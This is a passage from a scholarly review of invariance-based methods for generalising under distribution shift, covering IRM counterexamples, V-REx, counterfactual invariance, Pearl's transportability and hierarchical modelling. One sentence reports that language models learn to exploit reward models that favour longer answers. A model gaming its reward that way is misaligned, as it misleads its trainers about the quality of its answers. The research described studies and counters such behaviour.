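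This existence proof refutes the idea that a near-zero penalty guarantees invariance outside the training data. It does not show that training a network would produce such a contrived predictor, and one could construct a similar counterexample to almost any criterion that uses only training data.

### A zero penalty for the wrong predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether a predictor could satisfy the practical penalty, fit well and still not be invariant. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape matches the label, which is 1 or −1, 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

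The table shows how strongly each predictor leans towards the label that the shape indicates, and half its mean squared error.

| Predictor | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Error, training 1 | Error, training 2 | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

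The last predictor depends on colour more than ERM does, yet its penalty is zero in all three environments. In the test environment, its predictions are far too confident when the colour agrees with the shape (0.96, when the average label is 0) and not nearly confident enough when they disagree (0.29, when the average is 0.98). These errors cancel out because the penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions together would reduce the loss. Adding more environments of this kind would not help, because the condition is linear in the colour's reliability, so if it holds at two values it holds at all of them. Increasing $\lambda$ moves the solution smoothly from the ERM predictor to this one.

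All three predictors follow the shape when forced to choose a label, so each is right 90% of the time. The failure is in the confidence of the predictions, which matters to anyone who uses them as probabilities. In experiments on coloured digits with an ordinary network, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. IRM's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

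Even the exact constraint has problems. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two predictors are truly invariant, but the error of one varies with the environment. If that error is lower in the training environments, IRM chooses that predictor, even though the other has a lower worst-case error. Sampling error also causes problems. In a three-environment version, changing the match rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, left always predicting 0 as the solution under the gradient condition. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but nobody has a principled way to choose its value.

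### When the stable features already determine the label

IRM's success on Colored MNIST depends on the flipped labels. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a version without flipped labels, in which the digit contains all the information in the image about the label. IRM does no better than ERM on this version.

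They explain this with two binary features. The stable feature always equals the label, and the unstable one equals the stable one with a probability that varies by environment. One possible classifier adds the stable feature to half the unstable one and answers 1 if the total exceeds 0.75. It makes no errors in training, so it is optimal in every training environment and satisfies the IRM constraint, however many of these environments there are. But if the unstable feature takes the value 2 in a new environment, a case with a stable feature of 0 has a total of 1, and the classifier wrongly answers 1.

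Ahuja and colleagues also prove that no method can solve some problems of this type. If a gap separates the stable features of the two classes in the training data, many boundaries fit the data equally well, and a new environment can contain cases that those boundaries classify differently. Linear regression does not have this difficulty, because numerical targets determine the slope. Classification requires the assumption that new environments contain only values of the stable features that occurred in the training data.

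For the solvable cases, they propose an information bottleneck, which favors representations that retain only as much information about the input as accurate prediction requires. In the two-feature example, keeping both features retains more information than keeping only the stable one, without improving accuracy. In practice, they add the variance of the network's output to the IRM objective as a further penalty.

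The bottleneck alone is not enough, since an unstable feature can be simpler than the stable ones and still predict well. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend combining the bottleneck with the invariance penalty when a modeller doesn't know which situation applies. Their results support this only partly. On a synthetic classification problem with three environments, the error rate was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM and zero for the combined method. With six environments, the combined method had an error rate of 43%, while the bottleneck without the invariance penalty had 2%.

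Arjovsky and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Their paper ends with a dialogue in which two students conclude that ERM should do well when people label images consistently, because the relation between image and label is then nearly deterministic and stable. The example from Ahuja and colleagues shows that ERM can still fail in such cases when an irrelevant feature takes values that never occurred in training.

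### Equalising the errors

Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replace the gradient penalty with the variance of the environments' risks:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e} R^e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big).$$

They call this V-REx. They reason that later environments may differ in the same ways as the training environments, but by more. A related version minimises the largest weighted sum of the risks, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. With two environments and a lower limit of −1 on the weights, the environment with the higher risk gets a weight of 2 and the other gets −1, which exaggerates the difference between their risks. To reduce that difference, the method may make the model worse in the environment where it was doing best.

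V-REx fixes the two-bit failure. The misleading predictor has unequal training errors, 0.15 and 0.17, so a strong penalty rules it out, and the most accurate predictor with equal errors is the truly invariant one. V-REx does not fix the failure from too few environments, because the sum of the two environmental features gives equal errors in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and several other alternatives.

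On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM. Krueger and colleagues then also made the mix of digits or shades differ between the training environments, and V-REx did better than IRM in each variant. In the hardest conditions, none of 340 random settings for IRM beat chance, while V-REx beat chance in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the variant. On four standard benchmarks, V-REx, IRM and ERM performed about equally.

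V-REx is worse than IRM when some environments are noisier than others. In the original system from Arjovsky and colleagues, the correct rule has errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments from noise alone. V-REx penalises the rule for this difference in error, and IRM does not.

### Whether the label causes the input

IRM and V-REx use the same condition whatever the causal direction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this can be a mistake. They start from a variable $Z$ that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when the task is to infer a star rating from a review. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if changing $Z$, with all else fixed, would never change its output:

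$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Nobody can observe the same review written about a film of another genre, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that such a predictor must satisfy in observed data. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Applying them requires data from only one environment, if the data include $Z$ or a proxy for it.

In the film example, the rating causes the text, because the reviewer writes to explain the rating. The predictions must then be independent of genre among reviews *with the same rating*. Requiring the same distribution of predictions in every genre would be wrong. If 70% of reviews of romantic comedies are favourable and 30% of reviews of horror films are, even a perfect classifier predicts more favourable ratings for romantic comedies.

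Now suppose the task is to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review receives, and $Z$ is whether the review is positive. The text causes the votes, but suppose book buyers also tend to write positive reviews and vote generously. The predictions must be independent of $Z$ *overall*, but not among reviews with the same number of votes. A negative review that received many votes without generous book buyers was probably better written than a positive one with as many votes, so a good predictor should score its text higher. If the association between $Z$ and the votes came from how the reviews were selected, rather than from a common cause, the predictions would again have to be independent of $Z$ within each label, provided that the association is purely spurious.

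Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that these words carried information about an irrelevant variable. When they then swapped the altered words, the model with the matching penalty changed its predicted label in 1.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the mismatched penalty. When they swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, one model with the mismatched penalty was more sensitive to the change than the model with no penalty.

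The causal direction can be hard to settle even for handwritten digits. Schölkopf considers digit recognition anticausal, but a student in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues argues that a classifier imitates an annotator, who sees the image first and then chooses a label. Both accounts can be right, but about different data sets. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by logical relation, annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Veitch and colleagues therefore treat MNLI as anticausal, and the matching penalty substantially improved accuracy on the group of examples where accuracy was lowest. If the annotators had labelled existing sentences instead, the causal direction would have been reversed.

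*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes an alternative to IRM called MRI. It reverses IRM's condition by holding the average prediction for each label constant across environments. On one Colored MNIST variant, MRI's test loss was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRM with the same optimiser, 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for a model that could not use the spurious feature. With a different optimiser, IRM ended at 0.69, the loss from always predicting a probability of 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that matching predictions within each label could solve their original task as well as IRM, but warn that it can fail when the mix of digits changes between environments.

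### Invariance in large pretrained models

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the IRM paper, concedes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited". He blames the difficulty of the optimisation and the small amount of information in a label, which leaves too many representations compatible with the data. He still defends the principle, now for language models, whose outputs are long and structured. If a training corpus repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained to maximise likelihood would learn to repeat the error, even though radio, encyclopedias and teachers would all contradict it. Lopez-Paz therefore proposes judging statements by whether they hold across such sources, and sketches how to test this when a model is answering questions. The proposal depends on the sources being independent, since a hundred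 websites that copied one error would also agree.

Other researchers have adapted invariance penalties to particular stages of training or modifying large models. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats variants of a prompt as environments and uses an asymmetric penalty similar to that of V-REx. Training pulls the model's behaviour on open-ended variants towards its behaviour on variants whose answers a program can verify, which serve as fixed reference points. Ordinary V-REx could equalise the errors by making the model worse on the verifiable variants.

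*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies counterfactual invariance to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These scores often rise with an answer's length regardless of its quality, and the language model can learn to exploit this. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses one model's worked solutions to teach another to reason. It masks individual components of the gradient while training a small set of added parameters, instead of imposing constraints on whole environments. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) keeps IRM's division into a feature extractor and a classifier, and uses it to correct facts in models that handle both images and text.

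The original penalty is also still in use, and it still has familiar difficulties. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests it on text in which actors' names hint at the label. IRM relied on the names less than ERM did at all five penalty strengths, but the strength that reduced this reliance most did not give the best accuracy. The strongest penalty overcorrected, so that the names pushed predictions on positive examples in the opposite direction. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, includes IRM and the version with an information bottleneck. Its penalties that align features across sources match either the features as a whole or the features within each label, depending on whether the user specifies that the input causes the label or that the label causes the input.

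## The view that a causal model must come first

The right invariance penalty can depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, so someone has to know the causal direction before fitting the model. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, argues more generally that people should first state their assumptions about how the data came about. In his approach, they then work out from those assumptions which relations will stay the same in a new setting, and use the data to estimate them. ICP and IRM instead search the data for relations that have stayed the same.

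### Fitting data and interpreting data

In *Data versus Science*, Pearl (2020) divides researchers into two schools. The data-fitting school believes that sufficiently clever data mining will reveal how to make rational decisions. The data-interpreting school uses data to learn about the processes that generate them. Pearl places most of statistics and machine learning in the first school. His example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when figures from Italy and China differed because of political leadership, test reliability and honesty in reporting. A system that represented these influences could adjust for them and infer what would happen in Spain.

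Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, gives three arguments against relying on data alone, the first of which he calls expediency. Evolution may have produced intelligence from raw experience, but far too slowly for anyone to copy. In an epidemic, people have to act quickly on sparse and unreliable data, and they depend on existing models of how diseases spread. These models also help them decide what data to collect next.

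The argument from transparency is that some forms of stored knowledge cannot be used to answer certain questions, however much data went into them. Conditional probabilities, for example, do not by themselves predict the effects of actions. The argument from explainability is that a machine has to give its results in terms of cause and effect, however it reached them, because its users think in those terms when they evaluate a policy or assign blame.

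Only the argument from transparency is an objection to searching for invariance. If conditional probabilities don't predict the effects of actions, a conditional probability that happens to be the same in five hospitals may not predict them either. Expediency is a reason to use existing knowledge, but a user of ICP can do that too, and a machine could translate its results into causal language afterwards.

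### The exchange with Bengio

In *Causal Inference (CI)*, a blog post reviewing the previous year, Pearl (2023) objects to attempts to dismiss causal inference as a kind of "inductive bias". An inductive bias is a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others, such as smooth curves over jagged ones. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, had used the term in August 2020 when he commented on the blog version of Pearl's essay.

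Bengio accepted that scientists should combine data with what they know, though he added that supposed knowledge is sometimes wrong. He wanted to build machines that could learn about causes as babies and chimpanzees do, before anyone can tell them a theory. Such machines might learn from observations whose distribution changes because someone has intervened. He wrote that these observations are still data, but of a richer kind.

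Pearl replied that a baby learns more than a chimpanzee from the same experience because it is born with a richer template for organising what it sees. He argued that causal modelling provides a mathematical version of that template, and that this version contains no facts about any particular subject. He compared a researcher who looks for causal structure without it to someone searching a haystack for a needle without ever having seen one. Bengio agreed, and said he would class the template as an inductive bias.

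Much of this disagreement is about labels. Pearl allowed that a researcher might fill in the template from "invariant features of the data", which is what ICP tries to do. The two sides still differed over which field should guide the other. In an addendum to the 2021 paper, Pearl insists that machine learning should supplement causal inference, and that existing knowledge of causal inference should guide any search for causes.

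### Carrying a result from one city to another

The theory of transportability shows what a researcher can gain by starting from causal assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when the results of an experiment in one population can be used to infer a causal effect in another, where nobody has run the experiment. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older.

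Suppose that the treatment has the effects in the table, and that 80% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, compared with 40% in New York.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Los Angeles overall | New York overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery if treated | 70% | 60% | 68% | 64% |
| Recovery if untreated | 60% | 30% | 54% | 42% |
| Effect (percentage points) | 10 | 30 | 14 | 22 |

The New York column comes from a transport formula. Write do(x) for setting the treatment to x from outside, as a trial does, and mark New York's quantities with a star. With $z$ for the age group,

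$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The trial supplies the first factor and New York's census supplies the second. For treated New Yorkers this gives 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.64. As in Wager's example of the Californian welfare programme, the effect within each group is the same but the overall effects differ, here by 8 points. The formula needs no recovery data from New York, whereas a test of invariance needs such data from both cities.

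To justify the formula, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram. This is a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a square pointing to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Here a square points to age but not to recovery, because they assume that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

A set of variables $Z$ is S-admissible if the squares $S$ carry no further information about the outcome once $Z$ and the treatment are known:

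$$Y \perp S \mid Z, X \quad \text{in the diagram without the arrows into } X.$$

The analyst removes the arrows into $X$ because a trial overrides whatever normally determines who gets treated. If the researchers have measured an S-admissible set of pre-treatment variables, the formula is valid. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), which presents the theory to economists, notes that this criterion is easy to check on a graph. The criterion closely resembles the definition of an invariant set, but the analyst uses the diagram to determine whether it holds instead of testing it on data.

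Now suppose the researchers recorded scores on a language test instead of age. Language skill doesn't affect recovery and is only a proxy for age. In Los Angeles, everyone over 50 and a quarter of younger people score high, so 40% of the population does. In New York, 70% score high. Perhaps New York has the same age mix as Los Angeles, but five in eight of its younger people score high. The treatment then adds 14 points there, just as in Los Angeles. Or perhaps scores depend on age in the same way in both cities, and 60% of New Yorkers are over 50. The treatment then adds 22 points. Reweighting by test score gives 17 points, which is wrong in both cases.

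The scores alone do not show which explanation is right, so Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion rather than a statistical one. The right formula depends on which mechanism differs.

### Bareinboim's comment on ICP

Bareinboim has also welcomed the search for invariance. In a 2016 comment on a paper by Peters and colleagues, he praised them for using structural invariances to learn causal structure and called it "refreshing" to see this done so systematically in real applications.

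He also separated two assumptions behind the method. The first is that, once a variable's direct causes are fixed, intervening on anything else in the system does not affect it. The second is that the target's equation is the same in every environment. Bareinboim thought the second assumption was natural in many situations but not always necessary for causal inference.

A simple case from the 2014 paper shows why invariance can be unnecessary. Suppose New York has a different strain of the disease, so recovery works differently there, but New Yorkers take the treatment for reasons unrelated to their chances of recovery. The difference in recovery between treated and untreated New Yorkers is then the effect of the treatment in New York. With enough data from both cities, ICP would reject every set of predictors and output nothing, because the target's equation differs between them. An analyst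 who knows which mechanisms differ between the cities can estimate the effect from the New York data alone.

Bareinboim cited a more elaborate example, in which the populations differ in one step between treatment and outcome. The transport formula uses observations of the new population for that step and data from the trial for the rest.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that supports Pearl's claim that some questions cannot be answered from some forms of knowledge. The paper distinguishes three layers of information: what people observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened if they had acted differently.

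In their example, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if physicians gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. Some patients are naturally resistant to the disease and tend to have high blood pressure. Physicians prescribe the drug mainly for high blood pressure, so most of those who take it would probably have survived anyway. The drug helps resistant patients but harms everyone else.

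An analyst with blood-pressure records can work out the drug's true effect without an experiment, but only if blood pressure influences the prescription. Among the 24% of patients with high blood pressure, all of the treated and 70% of the untreated survive. Among the others, the figures are 1.6% and 31%. Weighting the two groups by size gives survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it. The same frequencies also fit a causal diagram in which the drug raises blood pressure. If that diagram were correct and there were no hidden confounder, the drug's effect would be the raw difference of 42 points in its favour.

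The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the point. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) formally states it, a higher layer collapses to a lower one for a given causal model if every model that agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. The models for which this happens have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. Observations therefore almost never determine the effects of interventions, and experiments almost never determine what would have happened otherwise, no matter how much data there is.

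In October 2020 Pearl told the statistician Ying Nian Wu that machine-learning research on transfer to new distributions had been futile, because non-experimental data cannot support such extrapolation, "shifting or not". The theorem does not support so strong a claim, because it limits only what data from a lower layer can show on their own. If environments differ because something has intervened in the system, data from several of them carry some information about interventions, even if nobody recorded what the interventions were.

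Two variables, X and Y, each take the value 0 or 1. In one environment, X is 1 in half of the cases and Y equals X 90% of the time. In another, X is 1 in 80% of the cases and Y still equals X 90% of the time, so the share of cases in which Y is 1 rises from 50% to 74%. If X causes Y, only the mechanism that determines X has changed. But if Y causes X, the mechanism that determines Y has changed and so has the one by which Y affects X, because the share of cases with X = 1 among those with Y = 1 has also risen, from 90% to 97%.

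The data fit both accounts. But an analyst can rule out the second by assuming that there is no hidden confounder and that the change of environment did not alter Y's equation, because under that account Y's distribution would then have stayed the same. ICP relies on exactly these assumptions. Pearl's rule is that policy questions require experimental data "or assumptions about such data", and the assumption that Y's equation did not change is of that kind. He is therefore right that the shifting data are not enough by themselves, but an analyst can supplement them with much less than a full causal diagram.

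### What robust agents must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether any system that copes with many distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, regardless of its training. Transportability theory doesn't settle this, because it allows only assumptions about causal structure, and a neural network may exploit other regularities.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision. It then receives a utility that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable in that environment. The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for instance by fixing it or adding a constant. A mixture applies different local interventions with given probabilities. The theorem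 has four main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the variables on which the utility depends. Classification meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
- The best policy is not the same for every distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all of these variables, including any that it cannot observe.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know here, it also needs when the shift is unknown.

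Under these assumptions, for almost all such tasks, the decisions of an agent with zero regret determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

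The proof extracts the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. As a simplified example, suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient is ill without observing anything. With probability $p$, an intervention exposes the patient to a toxin; otherwise, a different intervention makes the patient healthy. If exposure causes illness with probability $q$, the patient is ill with probability $pq$, and the best guess switches from "healthy" to "ill" when $pq = 1/2$. A switch at $p = 0.625$ therefore implies that $q = 0.8$. Repeating the procedure with an intervention that prevents exposure shows whether exposure affects the chance of illness.

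Low regret is a more demanding standard than low worst-case risk. In the earlier toxin example, using exposure alone minimises the worst-case risk if laboratories can be arbitrarily noisy, but its regret is 0.5 where the laboratory's noise variance is 1. An agent with low regret everywhere would have to rely on precise laboratories and discount the others. It would also have to adapt to interventions on the disease itself, which invariance methods usually exclude. A hospital that only wants protection against bad laboratories needs much less causal knowledge.

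The theorem supports Pearl's view that adapting to a wide range of changes requires causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that people have to supply that knowledge in advance. An agent could acquire it in training, if the training data contain enough information, and hold it in a form that nobody can easily read. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that must handle shifts in both its inputs and its labels. It has to learn whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs, which it cannot do from a single data set without further assumptions. Unlabelled inputs from new environments can in principle help, because if the labels cause the inputs, intervening on the labels changes the distribution of the inputs.

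Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold for decisions that change the environment, and a later paper extends it to such tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related argument about agents that must pursue many new goals rather than cope with new environments.

### Diagrams are often unavailable

Peters and colleagues consider it a major advantage that ICP needs neither a causal diagram nor a record of where the interventions acted. They argue that it is often difficult in practice to specify what a change of environment means. Nobody could confidently draw a selection diagram for the 6,170 genes in their yeast data. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that placing the squares in a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram.

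Defenders of invariance can also reply that data can contradict an assumption of invariance. In the discussion of the ICP paper, Peng Ding and Avi Feller pointed out that a similar assumption has testable implications when there are enough trials. In the language-test example, a test using recovery records could distinguish between the two explanations if the treatment is not yet available in New York and people of the same age recover at the same rate in both cities. Without the treatment, 54% of patients in New York would recover if the city has the same age mix as Los Angeles, and 42% would recover if 60% of its people are over 50.

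Both camps can check their assumptions when outcomes are available, since causal diagrams also have testable implications. Neither can fully check them in a new setting without outcomes, where a transport formula is most valuable. In that setting, Pearl and Bareinboim rely on knowledge of the mechanisms, while Peters and colleagues rely on how the relation has behaved in other environments. Dawid did not think such behavior justified conclusions about an entirely new environment.

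In a lecture at the University of California, Irvine, Pearl (2022) advised people without a causal model to study causal modelling anyway, because it would help them find a model and use it. This advice is reasonable for a researcher starting a project, but it doesn't help an analyst who has data from forty hospitals and must choose a predictor now.

In a 2018 reply to Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright, Pearl made the better argument that researchers may know little about why patients choose a treatment and still know a good deal about how two populations differ. He also appealed to a completeness theorem. If the algorithm for transportability finds no formula for a given diagram, no other method can find one without further assumptions. Pearl concluded that no one can dismiss the theory on the grounds that its assumptions are too strong.

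That conclusion holds only for methods that assume nothing about the shape of the relations. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that additive effects, for example, can make further results transportable. ICP in its basic form and anchor regression both assume linearity, so they can sometimes give an answer where a diagram alone would not.

Recent work combines elements of both approaches. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, cite the papers on ICP and IRM alongside Pearl's work as contributions to systems that withstand distribution shifts. They also hold that causal inference always needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical analysis. Bareinboim (2025) keeps to the model-first procedure, in which an inference engine takes a question, a set of causal assumptions and some data, and determines whether the assumptions and data are enough to compute the answer.

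*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) relies more on data. Its agent can learn from observations which mechanisms have changed, although someone still has to supply the causal model. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning by an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. The paper represents distribution shifts as interventions on the causal model. The agent does not have to know which shift has occurred, because it assigns probabilities to the possible environments as well as the possible states, and updates both as it makes observations. The best achievable value, as a function of these probabilities, keeps the mathematical form that a standard family of planning algorithms requires.

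## The case for ordinary fitting and for modelling the variation

Pearl objects that a search for invariance uses too little causal knowledge. Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers object instead to discarding predictors whose relation to the target varies, since these predictors can still be informative. They would rather gather data from more environments or estimate how much the relation varies.

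### When the pooled fit is the right target

Suppose that all hospitals, past and future, are random draws from one large population of hospitals, and that what matters is a model's average error over that population. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write out the consequence. If $D$ is the hospital and the model $f$ sees only a patient's readings $X$, then

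$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[P(f(X) \neq Y \mid D)\big] = P(f(X) \neq Y).$$

Averaging the error over hospitals gives the ordinary risk on pooled data, which is what ERM estimates. Because an invariant model is one of the candidates ERM can choose, it can't have a lower average error than the pooled fit when there is enough data from enough hospitals.

In the toxin example, suppose the laboratories' noise variance averages $\bar v$ over the population. A pooled fit to a representative sample of laboratories gives the reading a weight of $1/(1+\bar v)$ and has an average error of $\bar v/(1+\bar v)$. However much the laboratories differ, this is less than 1, the error from using exposure alone. The pooled fit from the two towns could do worse than exposure alone, but only in a population that those towns did not represent.

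The argument can also fail here. Suppose 95% of laboratories have a variance of 1 and 5% have a variance of 81, for an average of 5. The right weight is 1/6, which gives an average error of 0.83. But 60% of the time, ten laboratories picked at random include no high-variance laboratory. The modeller then sets the weight at 1/2, and the average error over the population is 1.5, which is worse than ignoring the reading. Even a million more patients from the same ten laboratories would not help, because the sample has too few laboratories.

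Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, defend ERM without assuming that environments are drawn at random. In their game, an adversary presents one new environment after another, each a mixture of environments from a fixed set, and the modeller refits after each. Regret is the modeller's total loss minus that of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight. They prove that no method has a better worst-case guarantee on regret than ERM. They also think that worst-case risk in a single new environment is often too conservative a standard, because no one expects an adversary to choose the next environment, such as a new hospital.

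In the toxin example, the pooled fit beats exposure alone on any mixture of the two towns. But mixtures are a narrow class, and a laboratory with a variance of 7 is not a mixture of laboratories with variances of 1 and 4. Reaching it requires extrapolating with weights of −1 and 2 on the towns, and the pooled fit's error there is 1.08. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that doing well on all such extrapolations is computationally intractable in general, but that a version of ERM with added noise still has the best possible regret. Their guarantee suits a hospital chain that learns the outcomes at each new site and refits, but it offers little to someone who can fit a model only once.

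Adding environments does not make the pooled fit invariant. In a simulation in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), increasing the number of environments to five improved an invariance-based method's estimates of the invariant coefficients, but improved pooled regression's estimates only slightly. A defender of ERM can accept this result, because ERM aims for low error rather than accurate estimates of those coefficients.

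ERM also has a limit that invariance doesn't remove. If the best answer for the same input differs between environments, any model without information about the environment will be wrong in some of them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in this case, a model given a description of the environment does strictly better on average. Suppose the best classifiers for two randomly drawn descriptions disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of cases, and each assigns its answer a probability at least $\gamma$ higher than any other answer. The description then reduces the error rate by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$.

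They tested this on sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative, often disagreeing. Adding the labeller's demographic profile to the input raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%, while IRM, which has no such information when it predicts, scored 48.1%. For star ratings by new Amazon reviewers, showing the model 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. This smaller gain is probably the better guide to ordinary applications, because the first is far larger than one would expect from facts like age and region. A large model scored 98.6% on pictures in four styles, where the style doesn't change the correct label, with or without a description of the style.

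### Partial pooling

A pooled regression gives every hospital the same coefficient, and separate regressions give each hospital its own. A hierarchical model does something in between. It assumes that the hospitals' true coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and estimates both from the data. If hospital $e$'s own regression gives the coefficient $b_e$ with standard error $s_e$, the model's estimate is

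$$\hat\beta_e = w_e\, b_e + (1 - w_e)\,\mu, \qquad w_e = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_e^2}.$$

This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. In *Bayesian methods have moved from plaything to practical tool* (2012), the statistician Andrew Gelman traces its rise to the 1970s, when education researchers needed to learn about groups with little data.

If regressions at three hospitals give coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, each with a standard error of 0.3, the variance of the three estimates is 0.25. Sampling error accounts for 0.09 of that, which leaves $\tau^2 = 0.16$. The table compares this estimate with a standard test of whether the three coefficients are equal, and shows how the results change if the same coefficients come from four times as many patients.

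| | Standard error 0.3 | Standard error 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| p-value of the test | 0.06 | 0.000015 |
| Verdict at the 5% level | invariance not rejected | invariance rejected |
| Estimated spread τ | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Weight on a hospital's own estimate | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Estimates after shrinkage | 0.68, 1, 1.32 | 0.545, 1, 1.455 |

The test result reverses, while the estimated spread hardly changes. This difference matters when predicting the coefficient at a fourth hospital. With a standard error of 0.3, someone who treats the coefficient as invariant because the test passed predicts a value of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.34. The hierarchical model also predicts 1, but with an interval from 0.03 to 1.97. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats $\tau$ as known when there are only three hospitals to estimate it from. The Bayesian method of Wu and colleagues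 doesn't estimate this spread, since its probabilities concern which set of predictors is exactly invariant, not how far the other sets are from invariance.

Gelman sees little difference between hierarchical modelling and the causal approach. In *Causal inference and generalization*, his 2021 response to *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, he wrote that he was glad to see more people working on the problem. He said his own general approach was hierarchical modelling, and he described the various methods as different ways to express "the same idea", partial pooling from one setting to another.

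Bareinboim (2012) had been less convinced and, after an exchange with Gelman, asked anyone to show how hierarchical modelling could solve "a simple toy problem", such as controlling for confounding or generalising to a new population. Gelman (2012) replied with applications in *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings*. Bareinboim's request was fair, because the shrinkage formula contains no causal direction and treats a cause of the disease and a symptom of it alike.

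That omission is a problem when someone uses a hierarchical model to identify causes. Yao (2021), in *A Bayesian reflection of "Invariance, Causality and Robustness"*, recasts Bühlmann's proposal as a single regression that includes all the predictors and lets each coefficient vary between environments, instead of testing every subset of predictors. With enough data, the estimated spread should go to zero for the direct causes, so that a spread of zero "means causality". This avoids multiple testing and extends easily to nonlinear models. Yao admits that someone still has to decide whether a variable such as country is an environment or just another predictor.

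The toxin example is a counterexample to Yao's rule. With both predictors in the regression, the coefficients of exposure and of the reading vary between the towns by the same amount, although exposure is the only direct cause and its effect never changes. This happens because the reading is an effect of the disease, and including it distorts the coefficient of exposure. The rule is safer when no predictor is an effect of the target. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, which turns the same kind of model into a formal method, gives such an example. In simulated data on how long buses wait at stops, the method found both true causes from 500 observations per stop, while ICP found one.

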